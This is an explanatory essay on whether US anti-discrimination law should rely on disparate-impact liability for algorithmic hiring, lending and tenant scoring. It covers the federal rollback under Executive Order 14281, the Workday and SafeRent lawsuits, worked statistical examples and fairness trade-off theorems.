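# Should algorithmic fairness law rely on disparate-impact liability?

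## The legal test and the federal government's retreat from it

Disparate impact is a doctrine of United States discrimination law. A rule that is neutral on its face can be unlawful, whatever its author intended, if it disproportionately harms a protected group without adequate justification. A protected group is people who share a trait that discrimination law covers, such as race, sex, age or disability. The other main kind of claim is disparate treatment, where the plaintiff must prove that someone was intentionally treated differently because of a protected trait. For example, an employer who throws away applications from women commits disparate treatment. In an example from Taft's *Executive Order 14281*, a law firm's briefing, an employer who asks for a high school diploma may be liable for disparate impact if members of some protected groups are statistically less likely to hold one.

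The distinction matters a good deal for the algorithms that companies now use to rank job applicants, price loans and score prospective tenants. A model has no motives, and its developers usually leave race and sex out of its data. It can still pick up a proxy, an input such as a postcode that carries information about a protected trait, and so reject one group far more often than another. A plaintiff who must prove intent will seldom succeed in a case over such a model. Disparate impact gives that plaintiff a claim, and since April 2025 the federal government has been trying to abolish it.

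### The three-step test

Courts decide disparate-impact cases in three steps, and the burden of proof shifts between the parties. Knappenberger (2026), in *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional*, describes the usual steps in employment cases. The plaintiff must first show that a specific policy causes a significant statistical disparity. The employer must then show business necessity, meaning that the practice serves a legitimate need such as predicting job performance. If the employer succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative (LDA), another practice or model that serves the same need with a smaller disparity.

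At the second step, the employer must prove that the procedure is job-related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity, according to National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026). A plausible rationale for the test is not enough. But an employer whose test does predict performance should win despite the disparity, unless somebody finds a better test.

Plaintiffs often have trouble early in a case because they must identify the practice that caused the harm. In 1991, Congress made an exception that lets a court treat an employer's whole decision-making process as one practice if its parts cannot be separated for analysis. The exception came well before machine-learned hiring tools, but it could help applicants who cannot separate the parts of a hiring model.

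### A worked example

Under the four-fifths rule, a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate is a sign of disparate impact. This rule of thumb comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the agency that enforces federal job-discrimination law, adopted with other federal agencies in 1978. Suppose a screening tool passes 300 of 500 applicants from one group and 200 of 500 from another. The selection rates are 60% and 40%, a ratio of 0.67, so the tool falls below the threshold. To meet it, the tool would have to pass 240 applicants from the second group, 40 more than it did.

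Chance is unlikely to explain a gap this large. If the two groups had the same underlying pass rate, the best estimate of that rate would be 50%, and the standard error of the difference would be √(0.5 × 0.5 × (1/500 + 1/500)), or about 0.032. The observed difference of 0.20 is more than six times that. The Supreme Court has treated a gap of more than two or three standard deviations as suspect. If 6 of 10 applicants passed from one group and 4 of 10 from the other, the ratio would still be 0.67, but the difference would be less than one standard error and could easily be due to chance.

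The rule can also miss large differences in failure rates. If a tool passes 96% of one group and 80% of another, the ratio is 0.83, which clears the threshold, although the second group fails five times as often. The drafters knew the rule was crude, so the guidelines allowed smaller differences to count if they were statistically and practically significant, and let employers discount larger ones based on small numbers of people.

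The ratio of 0.67 in the example, based on 1,000 applicants, would largely satisfy the first step of a plaintiff's case. It does not show why the gap exists. The ratio would be the same whether fewer people in the second group have a skill the job requires or the tool marks applicants down for something irrelevant, like a gap in employment. It also does not prove that anyone meant to discriminate, or that the tool is unlawful, since the employer has not yet offered a justification.

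### The legal basis for jobs, housing and loans

The doctrine goes back to *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). Duke Power had kept Black workers at a North Carolina plant in its lowest-paid department. When Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the federal law against job discrimination, took effect in 1965, the company dropped that policy but required a high school diploma for the better-paid departments. New hires also had to pass two aptitude tests. In the 1960 census, 34% of white men in North Carolina had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men. White employees without diplomas who had joined before the requirement were doing the work well. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously against the company, holding that a requirement that shuts out Black applicants must have a manifest relationship to the job, whatever the employer intended.

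In 1989 the Court made these cases much harder to win, in part by requiring employers only to produce evidence of a justification and leaving the burden of persuasion with the plaintiff. Congress reversed that in the Civil Rights Act of 1991, which wrote disparate impact and its burdens of proof into Title VII. The doctrine therefore no longer depends, in employment cases, on how judges read a general ban on discrimination.

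Housing law has no equivalent of the 1991 Act. There the doctrine depends on *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015), in which the Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate-impact claims. The case concerned where Texas allocated tax credits for low-income housing. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), an advocacy group that opposes the federal retreat, lists the Court's grounds in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*: the statute's language and purpose, the Court's reading of similar language elsewhere, and Congress's amendment of the Act after every federal appeals court to consider the question had accepted such claims. The majority also required plaintiffs to show "robust causality" between a policy and a disparity, so that defendants would not resort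 to quotas to avoid lawsuits.

The law is least settled in lending. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) bans discrimination in credit, but the Supreme Court has never decided whether that ban covers disparate impact. From 1977 until 2026, Regulation B, which implements the act, stated that Congress had intended an "effects test" modelled on *Griggs*. NCLC cites the Senate and House committee reports as evidence of that intent. It also cites a 1994 statement in which the Justice Department and the main financial regulators accepted the doctrine.

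The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes Regulation B, now reads the Act as excluding disparate-impact claims. It argues that the statute's wording must prevail over the old interpretation. According to Winthrop & Weinstine's *CFPB Finalizes Rule to Eliminate Disparate Impact from Regulation B*, it also notes that the Supreme Court has never found disparate-impact claims available under every discrimination law. NCLC replies by citing *Inclusive Communities*, where the Court said that such laws cover disparate impact if their wording refers to "the consequences of actions" as well as to intent, and if that reading fits the law's purpose. That passage helps the CFPB at least as much, because Title VII has the words "otherwise adversely affect" and the Fair Housing Act has "otherwise make unavailable", while ECOA has no comparable phrase. The case for disparate impact in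 lending therefore rests mostly on history. It is weaker than the cases for employment and housing, though fifty years of consistent practice is substantial support.

### Algorithms under the Biden administration

Between 2021 and 2024 federal agencies applied these existing laws to software without asking Congress for new ones. In April 2023 the CFPB, the EEOC, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division issued a joint statement that their powers covered automated systems, and they named unrepresentative data and opaque models among the sources of discrimination. In guidance for employers that May, the EEOC treated hiring software like any other selection procedure, suggested the four-fifths rule as an initial check, and warned that an employer could be liable for a vendor's tool. The main enforcement result was in housing. In June 2022 the Justice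 Department settled a suit alleging, under both disparate-treatment and disparate-impact theories, that Meta's advertising algorithms steered housing ads by race and sex. Meta paid a civil penalty of $115,054, which was the maximum under the Fair Housing Act but trivial for the company. More significantly, it dropped a tool that found audiences resembling an advertiser's existing customers and built a system to narrow the gap between the people eligible to see a housing ad and those who saw it. Unlike the settlement, the joint statement and the employment guidance were not binding, and a new administration could withdraw them at will.

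### Executive Order 14281

President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*, on April 23, 2025 (Federal Register, 2025). The order does not mention algorithms. In its opening section, Trump argues against disparate impact as such, describing it as a "near insurmountable presumption of unlawful discrimination" wherever outcomes differ among groups. This description of the three-step test is wrong, because the defendant can justify the disparity. Trump's more serious charge is that fear of liability "all but requires" businesses to consider race and balance their numbers, which he says violates the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection.

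Trump's stated policy is to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". He told all agencies to deprioritize enforcement of all statutes and regulations to the extent that they include such liability. The list of examples begins with the section of Title VII that contains the 1991 amendments, so the instruction covered a law that Congress had passed as well as the agencies' own rules.

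The Attorney General and the chair of the EEOC had 45 days to assess every pending investigation and lawsuit that relied on disparate impact and to act in line with the new policy. The agencies responsible for lending, housing and consumer protection had the same deadline for their own proceedings. All agencies had 90 days to evaluate existing consent judgments and permanent injunctions. These are court orders, so an agency generally has to ask a judge to end one early.

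Trump dealt separately with Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which bans race discrimination by recipients of federal money, such as police departments, schools and hospitals. He revoked the 1966 and 1973 presidential approvals of the Justice Department's disparate-impact regulations under Title VI and instructed the Attorney General to begin repealing or amending the equivalent rules at every other agency.

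In the same order, Trump asked the Attorney General to report on state laws that impose disparate-impact liability and to determine whether federal authority preempts (displaces) them or whether they have "constitutional infirmities" that warrant federal action.

### What the agencies did

The Department of Justice (2025) repealed the disparate-impact parts of its Title VI regulations in a final rule that took effect on December 10, 2025, the day it was published. The main provision it removed banned "criteria or methods of administration" that have a discriminatory effect, which was broad enough to cover software used by police or courts. The Department also deleted the word "effect" from its rule on where funding recipients place their facilities, and removed provisions on employment practices and affirmative action.

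The Department of Justice's legal argument for repealing its Title VI disparate-impact regulations draws on *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), in which the Supreme Court said that Title VI itself prohibits only intentional discrimination. The Court assumed, without deciding, that regulations could go further. The department now thinks they cannot, because a 2024 decision, *Loper Bright*, requires courts to find a statute's single best meaning without deferring to an agency's interpretation. The department has a fair point about the text of Title VI. But the repeal matters more than its technical form suggests, because *Sandoval* had also barred private people from suing to enforce these regulations, which left the federal government as their only enforcer.

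The CFPB made the change in a new Regulation B, published on April 22, 2026 and effective July 21. It adopted the rule as proposed, although most of the roughly 64,500 comments opposed it, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*. The regulation now states that the Act "does not provide that the 'effects test' applies". The Bureau also narrowed the ban on discouraging people from applying for credit and restricted the special lending programs that for-profit lenders run for disadvantaged groups.

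Under the new official commentary, as NCLC quotes it, neutral criteria can still break the law if they are proxies "designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging individuals" by protected trait. A lender who picks postcodes in order to avoid Black borrowers therefore remains liable, but one whose model learns on its own to mark down the same postcodes is not, at least under the regulation, so long as nobody intended the result. Such unintended proxies are surely more common in machine learning than deliberate ones.

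Opponents have challenged the rule in court twice. The National Fair Housing Alliance sued in Washington before the rule took effect, arguing that it conflicts with the Act and that the Bureau took procedural shortcuts, including a comment period of only 32 days. The Alliance did not seek temporary relief, so the rule took effect on schedule. On October 29, 2026, the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed a second suit, in federal court in Massachusetts, as Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* describes this suit as widening an "ongoing legal battle". There is no report of a ruling in either case. Greenberg Traurig, a law firm that represents the industry, writes in *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate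 Impact and Discouragement Standards* that it remains unclear whether courts will agree with the Bureau.

The FTC also renounced disparate-impact discrimination cases in the summer of 2026, saying they exceed its authority and effectively make companies base decisions on race, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*. In January 2026, the Department of Housing and Urban Development had proposed repealing its own disparate-impact rule.

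The EEOC faced a larger task in abandoning disparate impact, because the doctrine is in Title VII, the statute it enforces. It began with its caseload. In September 2025 the Associated Press reported on an internal memo that told EEOC offices to close, by the end of that month, charges based solely on disparate impact. A charge is the complaint a worker must file with the agency before suing under Title VII. A worker whose charge is closed receives a notice of the right to sue and can still go to court, but loses the help of an investigator with the power to demand the employer's records. For an applicant rejected by software, those records may be the only evidence that a disparity exists.

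The Commission could not change policy until October 2025, when the Senate confirmed a third commissioner and restored its quorum, with a Republican majority, according to Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026). The Commission then turned to the Uniform Guidelines, the source of the four-fifths rule. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel called them unconstitutional, and OPM, the federal government's personnel office, cited that opinion when it removed references to them from its hiring regulations. The EEOC's own withdrawal is not final. National Law Review reported in July that the agency's regulatory agenda scheduled a final rule on the interpretive part of the guidelines for November 2026, effective in January 2027, but listed only a proposal for the record-keeping part. The Commission later sent its planned withdrawal to the White House for review, according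 to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. No final rule had appeared by early December.

Employers may not gain much from the guidelines' withdrawal. The guidelines explained how to validate a test, that is, how to show that its scores predict job performance, and courts had long accepted that method as the way to prove business necessity. National Law Review points out that withdrawal removes this safe harbor but leaves employers' liability unchanged. An employer whose hiring algorithm produces a disparity would still have to justify it, with less official guidance on what counts as a justification.

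The EEOC is also cutting back the material people could use to detect disparities. In July 2026 it voted 2–1 to propose ending the annual reports in which larger employers break down their workforce by race and sex, according to Seyfarth's *EEOC Votes 2-1 to Advance Proposal Rescinding EEO-1 and Related Reports* (2026). On October 28 it rescinded, with immediate effect, its 2012 guidance warning employers that blanket exclusions based on arrest and conviction records could have a disparate impact. Many employers now automate these background checks.

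### What an executive order cannot change

A president can set federal agencies' priorities and direct them to rewrite their regulations, but he cannot repeal a statute or overrule the Supreme Court. The closing provisions of Trump's order accordingly make it subject to "applicable law". The 1991 amendments to Title VII remain in force until Congress changes them or a court strikes them down, and *Inclusive Communities* still binds lower courts in housing cases.

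Private plaintiffs can still sue under both of those laws. They, not federal agencies, brought the best-known cases against algorithmic screening, which targeted the hiring-software company Workday and the tenant-scoring company SafeRent. Their position is worse in lending. A borrower can still argue that ECOA covers disparate impact, and after *Loper Bright* courts don't have to defer to the CFPB's contrary reading. But ECOA also protects lenders who comply in good faith with an official rule, even if a court later invalidates it. While the new Regulation B stands, a lender has a strong defense for whatever it does in reliance on it. Mortgage borrowers can avoid this problem by suing under the Fair Housing Act, but people seeking car loans or credit cards have to rely on state law.

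Many states provide for disparate-impact liability. NCLC names California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York as having strong statutes on credit discrimination, and New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders in writing that a disparate impact may be unlawful there. In September 2026, fourteen state attorneys general issued guidance stating that federal and state civil-rights protections remain enforceable in housing, lending, employment, education and healthcare (Smith, 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*). Companies that operate nationwide increasingly have to meet the most demanding state's requirements in practice, according to National Law Review.

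## Whether the test works on hiring, lending and rental algorithms

The laws that survive the federal retreat will do little for people rejected by software unless the three-step test works on software. Civil-rights organizations believe that it does, and that a law covering only intentional discrimination does not. They argue that developers train a model on records of past decisions or outcomes, and the model finds whatever predicts them. If managers used to prefer men, a model trained on their choices will tend to prefer men too. Dastin (2018) reported for Reuters that Amazon had abandoned an experimental recruiting tool trained on ten years of mostly male résumés. The tool marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". Amazon's engineers neutralized that term but could not be sure the tool would not find other proxies.

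This result could have occurred without anyone at Amazon wanting it. Even a company that learns of such a disparity and keeps using the tool may not be liable under a law that prohibits only intentional discrimination. The Supreme Court held in *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), a constitutional case, that discriminatory intent means acting "because of" the harm to a group, not merely "in spite of" it.

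The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, in *Trump’s Executive Order*, argues that plaintiffs who get through all three steps have proved that a practice harmed them unnecessarily and so denied them "an equal opportunity to succeed". The coalition adds that many models do not choose between rival candidates, and that a tool that estimates the value of a family's home or a patient's risk of cancer can also give results skewed by race. The National Fair Housing Alliance, in *Comments on HUD’s Implementation of the Fair Housing Act’s Disparate Impact Standard* (2026), likewise describes the doctrine as a way to remove "unnecessary and arbitrary barriers to equal opportunity".

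The word "unnecessary" matters because models also learn real and relevant differences, such as income differences that affect who repays a loan. The organizations argue convincingly that a law that covers only intentional discrimination leaves a gap. Disparate-impact liability fills that gap only if courts can determine which practice caused a disparity, who is responsible for it, and whether it was justified.

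### Mobley v. Workday

Workday sells software that employers use to collect and screen job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression, sued the company in 2023. Judge Lin (2024) summarized his allegations in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. Since 2017 Mobley had applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform, and every employer had turned him down. One rejection came less than an hour after he applied at 12:55 a.m. Another was for a job whose requirements matched the contract work he was already doing for the same company. His résumé shows that he graduated in 1995 from Morehouse, a historically Black men's college, so it contains proxies for his race, sex and age.

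The court dismissed Mobley's first complaint in January 2024. According to the law firm Proskauer (2024), the court found that his own experience was not enough to show a broad disparity caused by a specific practice. He also had not made clear "what or whose specific use of the tools" he was challenging. Plaintiffs usually face this difficulty at the first step, and software makes it worse because one company builds the tool and another uses it.

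Mobley amended his complaint, and in July 2024 Lin ruled that a vendor can be liable as the employers' agent. Title VII and the federal laws on age and disability discrimination all count "any agent" of an employer as an employer. Mobley alleged that employers had handed Workday part of their traditional job of deciding which applicants advance, and Lin reasoned that employers cannot escape liability by delegating that job. She rejected his alternative claim that Workday was an employment agency. Epstein Becker Green's *California District Court Rules That Software Vendor Is Subject to Title VII* quotes her explanation that agencies are liable for failing to refer people to employers, while the rules for employers cover functions such as hiring.

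In the same ruling, Lin let the disparate-impact claims proceed but dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination, because Mobley had not alleged facts showing that Workday meant employers to use its tools to discriminate. If the law covered only intentional discrimination, Mobley's federal case would have failed at that point, which is consistent with the civil-rights organizations' argument. But at this stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true, so Lin did not decide whether Workday's tools harm anyone.

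In May 2025 she preliminarily certified a collective for the age claim, which let other applicants aged 40 and over receive notice of the suit and join it. According to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*, she found that Mobley had adequately alleged a "unified policy" of using Workday's AI to evaluate everyone in the group. More than 15,000 people have joined. The age claim is legally weaker than the race claim. An employer can defeat an age claim by showing that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age, even if the plaintiff identifies a less discriminatory alternative. Two federal appeals courts elsewhere have also held that job applicants cannot bring disparate-impact claims under the age statute.

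On June 22, 2026, Lin refused to dismiss most of the later additions to the suit (Claims Journal, *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools*, 2026). She held that California's discrimination law could cover applicants and jobs in other states, because Workday had allegedly acted from its California headquarters. She also allowed a claim that the software screens out disabled people through proxies such as gaps in employment. She dismissed a claim on behalf of Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had not followed the proper procedure for adding it. Workday replied that its technology "looks only at job qualifications" and that it tests its products for harm to protected groups. The first part of this reply does little to answer the claim about gaps, because an employment gap can look like a fact about qualifications and still reflect illness.

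The plaintiffs now want to represent nationwide classes of applicants on race, sex, age and disability. Workday opposed them on November 10, 2026, and asked Lin to break up the age collective. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarizes its arguments, which are mostly about the first step. Workday argues that two companies built the three challenged features and trained them on different data, and that each customer decides whether to switch them on and how to configure them. If Lin agrees that there is no common practice, applicants may have to sue employer by employer. Congress's 1991 exception for inseparable parts of a decision-making process would not obviously help them, because it concerns one employer's process and this suit covers hundreds.

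Workday also says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of the people in the collective, and that applicants report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled a challenged feature and nearly 500 that had not. That comparison proves little, because most applications for most jobs end in rejection or silence, and only selection rates by group could reveal a disparity. Workday raises a more serious problem for the plaintiffs when it says that their expert did not analyze age, because their data do not include it, and declined to give an opinion on causation. Without ages, or some way to estimate them, the plaintiffs cannot measure an age disparity. Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027.

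### Louis v. SafeRent

Courts have also considered a simpler product, a tenant-screening score. SafeRent Solutions sold landlords a single score for each applicant, based on eviction records and credit history, including debts unrelated to rent. Mary Louis, a Black woman in Massachusetts, applied for an apartment in 2021 with a good reference from her landlord of 17 years. She had a housing voucher, a government subsidy that pays part of a low-income tenant's rent. SafeRent gave her a score of 324, and the building's management company turned her down and allowed no appeal.

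Louis and another Black voucher holder, Monica Douglas, sued in 2022. They argued that the score measured the wrong risk because it ignored the voucher, which on average covers more than 70% of the rent. Black and Hispanic applicants are more likely to hold vouchers and tend to have lower credit scores, so the plaintiffs said the omission caused a racial disparity that violated the Fair Housing Act. They also sued under Massachusetts law, which protects people who receive housing subsidies.

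SafeRent replied that it only supplied a report and that landlords made the decisions. In July 2023 Judge Angel Kelley let the main discrimination claims go ahead. But the same month, after a trial in Connecticut, another federal judge ruled for CoreLogic, which sold landlords a filter for criminal records, finding that the landlord, not the vendor, had made the housing decision.

SafeRent settled for about $2.3 million, including legal fees, and Kelley approved the agreement in November 2024. For five years, SafeRent may not give landlords a score or an accept-or-decline recommendation for applicants with vouchers unless an independent organization that the plaintiffs accept has validated the score for those applicants. SafeRent did not admit wrongdoing, and neither this case nor *Mobley* has established that a vendor's algorithm broke the law. The plaintiffs in *Louis* did get SafeRent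 to change its product, probably partly because they could challenge a single score with one obvious omission.

### When accurate prediction counts as justification

Neither case has produced a ruling on business necessity, the stage at which Barocas and Selbst (2016), in *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, expected the doctrine to fail. Developers design a machine-learning model to find whatever predicts a chosen outcome, so an employer whose hiring model works at all already has much of what it needs to show business necessity. Barocas and Selbst concluded that Title VII would appear to allow such models even when the correlations reflect past prejudice.

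Suppose an employer trains a model to predict which applicants will stay for two years. If women used to leave early because their managers harassed them, the model will learn to give lower scores to women, or to people whose résumés resemble theirs. Its predictions may be accurate, and reducing turnover is a legitimate aim, so the employer could justify a disparity that its own misconduct created.

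One reply is that courts can examine which outcome a model predicts as well as how accurately it predicts it. In *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975), an employer defended its tests by showing that the scores matched supervisors' rankings of workers. The Supreme Court rejected the evidence, partly because nobody could tell what standards the supervisors had applied. A medical example shows how much the choice of outcome can matter. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) examined software that selected patients for extra care by predicting their costs. It predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients, but less money had been spent on Black patients than on equally sick white patients. Correcting this disparity would have raised the Black share of the patients selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

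Kim (2017), in *Data-Driven Discrimination at Work*, goes further and proposes that courts read Title VII to require an employer that relies on a correlation to show that the data behind it are accurate and unbiased. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2018), in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, are more optimistic about the evidence. An investigator can inspect a model's training data and the outcome its developers chose for it to predict, and can rerun the model with different inputs, which is impossible with a manager's memory. But this advantage exists only if companies have to keep those records and hand them over.

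These replies are much stronger when the model predicts a poor measure of what the company needs than when it predicts a sound one. A default on a loan is a real loss to the lender, even if one group defaults more often because past discrimination left it with fewer savings. A lender whose model predicts defaults well should usually win at the second step. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights offers this as reassurance, saying that companies acting in good faith "typically do not have a problem" showing business necessity. The doctrine has never covered every inherited disadvantage. The plaintiff's best chance against an accurate model is therefore to show a less discriminatory alternative at the third step.

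### HUD's rule, from 2013 to 2026

The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) has tried more than once to settle how a defendant can justify a model. Its 2013 rule wrote the three-step test into its Fair Housing Act regulations. At the second step, the defendant had to prove that the practice was necessary to achieve a "substantial, legitimate, nondiscriminatory" interest.

In August 2019, during the first Trump administration, HUD proposed three special defenses for algorithms. A defendant could have won by showing any of the following:

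- The model's main inputs were not close proxies for protected traits, and the model predicted credit risk or something similar.
- A recognized third party that sets industry standards had produced the model, and the defendant was using it as intended.
- A neutral expert had validated the model and found no close proxies among its inputs.

Several harmless-looking inputs can together reveal a person's race, a common problem that checking inputs one at a time would miss. The defense for third-party models could have left some applicants with nobody to sue, because a landlord would have blamed the vendor and the vendor, like SafeRent, would have said that the landlord made the decision.

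HUD dropped all three from its final rule in September 2020 but kept a more general "outcome prediction" defense. If a lender's model approved fewer people from one group, the lender could defend the model by showing how often the borrowers it approved had defaulted. HUD reasoned that if the model had been too strict with that group, the group's approved members would default less often than other borrowers, so a default rate at least as high would show that the model had not been too strict.

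A federal court in Massachusetts blocked the rule in October 2020, before it took effect. According to HUD (2023), the court found that this defense and several other changes risked "effectively neutering" disparate-impact liability and were probably unsupported by *Inclusive Communities*. Under the Biden administration, HUD agreed with much of the criticism and formally restored the 2013 rule, effective May 2023.

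In January 2026, HUD (2026) proposed to delete the rule and leave the subject to the courts. It argued that judges no longer owe its interpretation deference after *Loper Bright*, and that the repeal would not "affect any rights or obligations". The second claim is largely true of lawsuits, because the Supreme Court has already held that the Act covers disparate impact. It is much less true of complaints to HUD, which received 1,710 in 2024. The National Fair Housing Alliance points out that the Act requires HUD to investigate every complaint and that the rule contains the standards for doing so. HUD had already told its staff in September 2025 to prioritize openly discriminatory conduct, which a tenant-scoring model is unlikely to involve.

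The repeal is not final. In August, HUD (2026) also proposed removing disparate impact from its separate rules for recipients of federal money, and it reopened comments on the subject for 60 days. It had published no final rule by early December, so the 2013 test formally remains in its regulations.

### Rival measures of disparity

HUD's 2020 defense compared default rates among approved borrowers, while the four-fifths rule compares approval rates. The same model can therefore pass one test and fail the other.

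In a hypothetical example, a lender scores two groups of 1,000 borrowers, in which 20% of group A and 40% of group B would default. The score sorts them into a safer band, where 10% would default, and a riskier band, where 50% would. Each band's default rate is the same for both groups, so in that sense the score is equally accurate for both. The lender approves only borrowers in the safer band.

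| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Borrowers who would repay | 800 | 600 |
| Approved | 750 (75%) | 250 (25%) |
| Defaults among those approved | 75 (10%) | 25 (10%) |
| Refused | 250 | 750 |
| Refused, but would have repaid | 125 | 375 |
| Share of good borrowers refused | 15.6% | 62.5% |

The ratio of approval rates is 0.33, far below the four-fifths threshold. Yet HUD's 2020 defense would probably have protected the lender, because approved borrowers default equally often in both groups. Good borrowers in group B have the strongest complaint, since the lender refuses them four times as often as it refuses good borrowers in group A. A real lender would struggle to calculate that last figure because it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. Approval rates are much easier to obtain, which is a good practical reason for courts to start with them.

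A better choice of cutoff cannot make all these differences disappear. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact*, proved this with a short piece of algebra. Let p be the share of a group that would default, and let PPV be the share of refused borrowers who really would have defaulted. FPR is the share of good borrowers the lender refuses, and FNR is the share of defaulters it approves. The lender then wrongly refuses (1 − p) × FPR of the group and rightly refuses p × (1 − FNR). Dividing the first by the second gives (1 − PPV)/PPV, and so:

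FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

In the example, PPV is 0.5 for both groups, so the middle term is 1. The formula gives an FPR of 0.25 × 0.625, or 15.6%, for group A and 0.667 × 0.9375, or 62.5%, for group B. If two groups have different default rates but the same PPV, between 0 and 1, their FPRs and FNRs cannot both be equal.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that express a probability. They considered three conditions: a given score means the same risk in each group, borrowers who repay have the same average score in each group, and borrowers who default also have the same average score in each group. All three can hold only if the groups have the same default rate or the score predicts perfectly.

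Disparate-impact law is compatible with these theorems because it doesn't require equality on any measure, let alone every measure. When one group's approval rate is low relative to another's, the lender only has to justify its score, which it can do by showing that the score predicts default. The theorems do limit what a plaintiff can infer from unequal error rates, since even a carefully built score will have them when default rates differ between groups.

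They also allow for a better score. Suppose the lender adds applicants' records of paying rent, and the riskier band now has a default rate of 60% while the safer band stays at 10%. The lender can approve 800 people from group A and 400 from group B. It then refuses 10% of the good borrowers in group A, down from 15.6%, and 40% of those in group B, down from 62.5%. The error rates are still unequal, as they must be, but the lender makes more loans at the same default rate and with a smaller disparity. A court could therefore find the old score unlawful without deciding which definition of fairness is correct.

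## Whether the test forces decision-makers to take account of race

To look for a less discriminatory scoring model, a lender must compare results for different racial groups and choose a model partly because of that comparison. Opponents of disparate-impact liability think the law should discourage this. They argue that a disparity alone exposes a firm to liability, that firms respond by adjusting their decisions to bring the groups' results closer, and that doing so is disparate treatment. If they are right, the doctrine pushes firms into the intentional discrimination that the same statutes prohibit.

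### From Ricci to the June 2026 opinion

The argument's main example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). New Haven, Connecticut, gave its firefighters promotion exams in 2003, and white candidates did much better than Black and Hispanic ones. The city feared a disparate-impact suit and threw out the results. Firefighters who had done well sued, and the Supreme Court ruled for them 5–4. The majority held that rejecting results because of the race of the people who passed is disparate treatment. It said an employer may do so only if it has a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise lose a disparate-impact case, and it found that New Haven lacked one.

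Justice Antonin Scalia agreed but wrote separately that the Court had only postponed a conflict between disparate impact and the Constitution. He wrote that the doctrine puts "a racial thumb on the scales" because employers have to evaluate the racial outcomes of their policies and make decisions because of them. If the government may not discriminate by race, he reasoned, it may not make employers do so either. But he suggested that the doctrine might survive as a tool to "smoke out" hidden intentional discrimination.

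Law professor Gail Heriot made a broader argument in *Title VII Disparate Impact Liability Makes Almost Everything Presumptively Illegal* (2020), that nearly every job requirement disadvantages some racial, ethnic, religious or sex group, so an employer can rarely be sure that a requirement is legally safe. The Uniform Guidelines list 34 "essential" items of documentation for one common kind of validation study. Heriot thinks a typical employer would find them incomprehensible and would experiment less with new ways of hiring. Her complaint about compliance costs appeals to libertarians as well as conservatives.

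The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel adopted much of this reasoning in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (June 9, 2026), which answers a question from the chair of the EEOC. The office concluded that the EEOC's approach is unconstitutional, but that Title VII itself can survive if three limits apply.

The limit on justification is the most drastic. An employer would need to show only that a practice is a rational way to serve a valid purpose, and aptitude tests, background checks and high school diploma requirements would be presumed job-related. This is hard to reconcile with the statute, which makes the employer prove its justification, or with *Griggs*, in which the Court struck down Duke Power's diploma requirement. The office answers that there was at least a serious risk of intentional discrimination at the company. That may well be true,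 but the Court accepted a finding that Duke Power had not intended to discriminate and ruled against it anyway.

The office would require plaintiffs to identify a specific practice and show that it caused the disparity, which is mostly existing law. Plaintiffs would also have to prove that an alternative is equally effective, including in cost, and they would lose if its cost or effectiveness were "reasonably debatable". On this point the office relies partly on *Wards Cove*, a 1989 decision that Congress partly reversed in 1991, when it told courts to apply the law on alternatives as it stood the day before that decision. The office can point to similar language from 1988, but only four justices joined it.

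The opinion's best support is *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), a voting-rights case. Congress had amended the Voting Rights Act to prohibit discriminatory results, and courts had read the amendment broadly for decades. In *Callais* the Supreme Court held that the amendment imposes liability only when the circumstances strongly suggest intentional discrimination. The office would read Title VII the same way. If courts agreed, disparate impact would become another method of proving intent, and it would rarely cover a model that used a proxy by accident. *Callais* does not decide how to read Title VII, but it makes the opponents' position much more plausible than it was when Scalia wrote alone.

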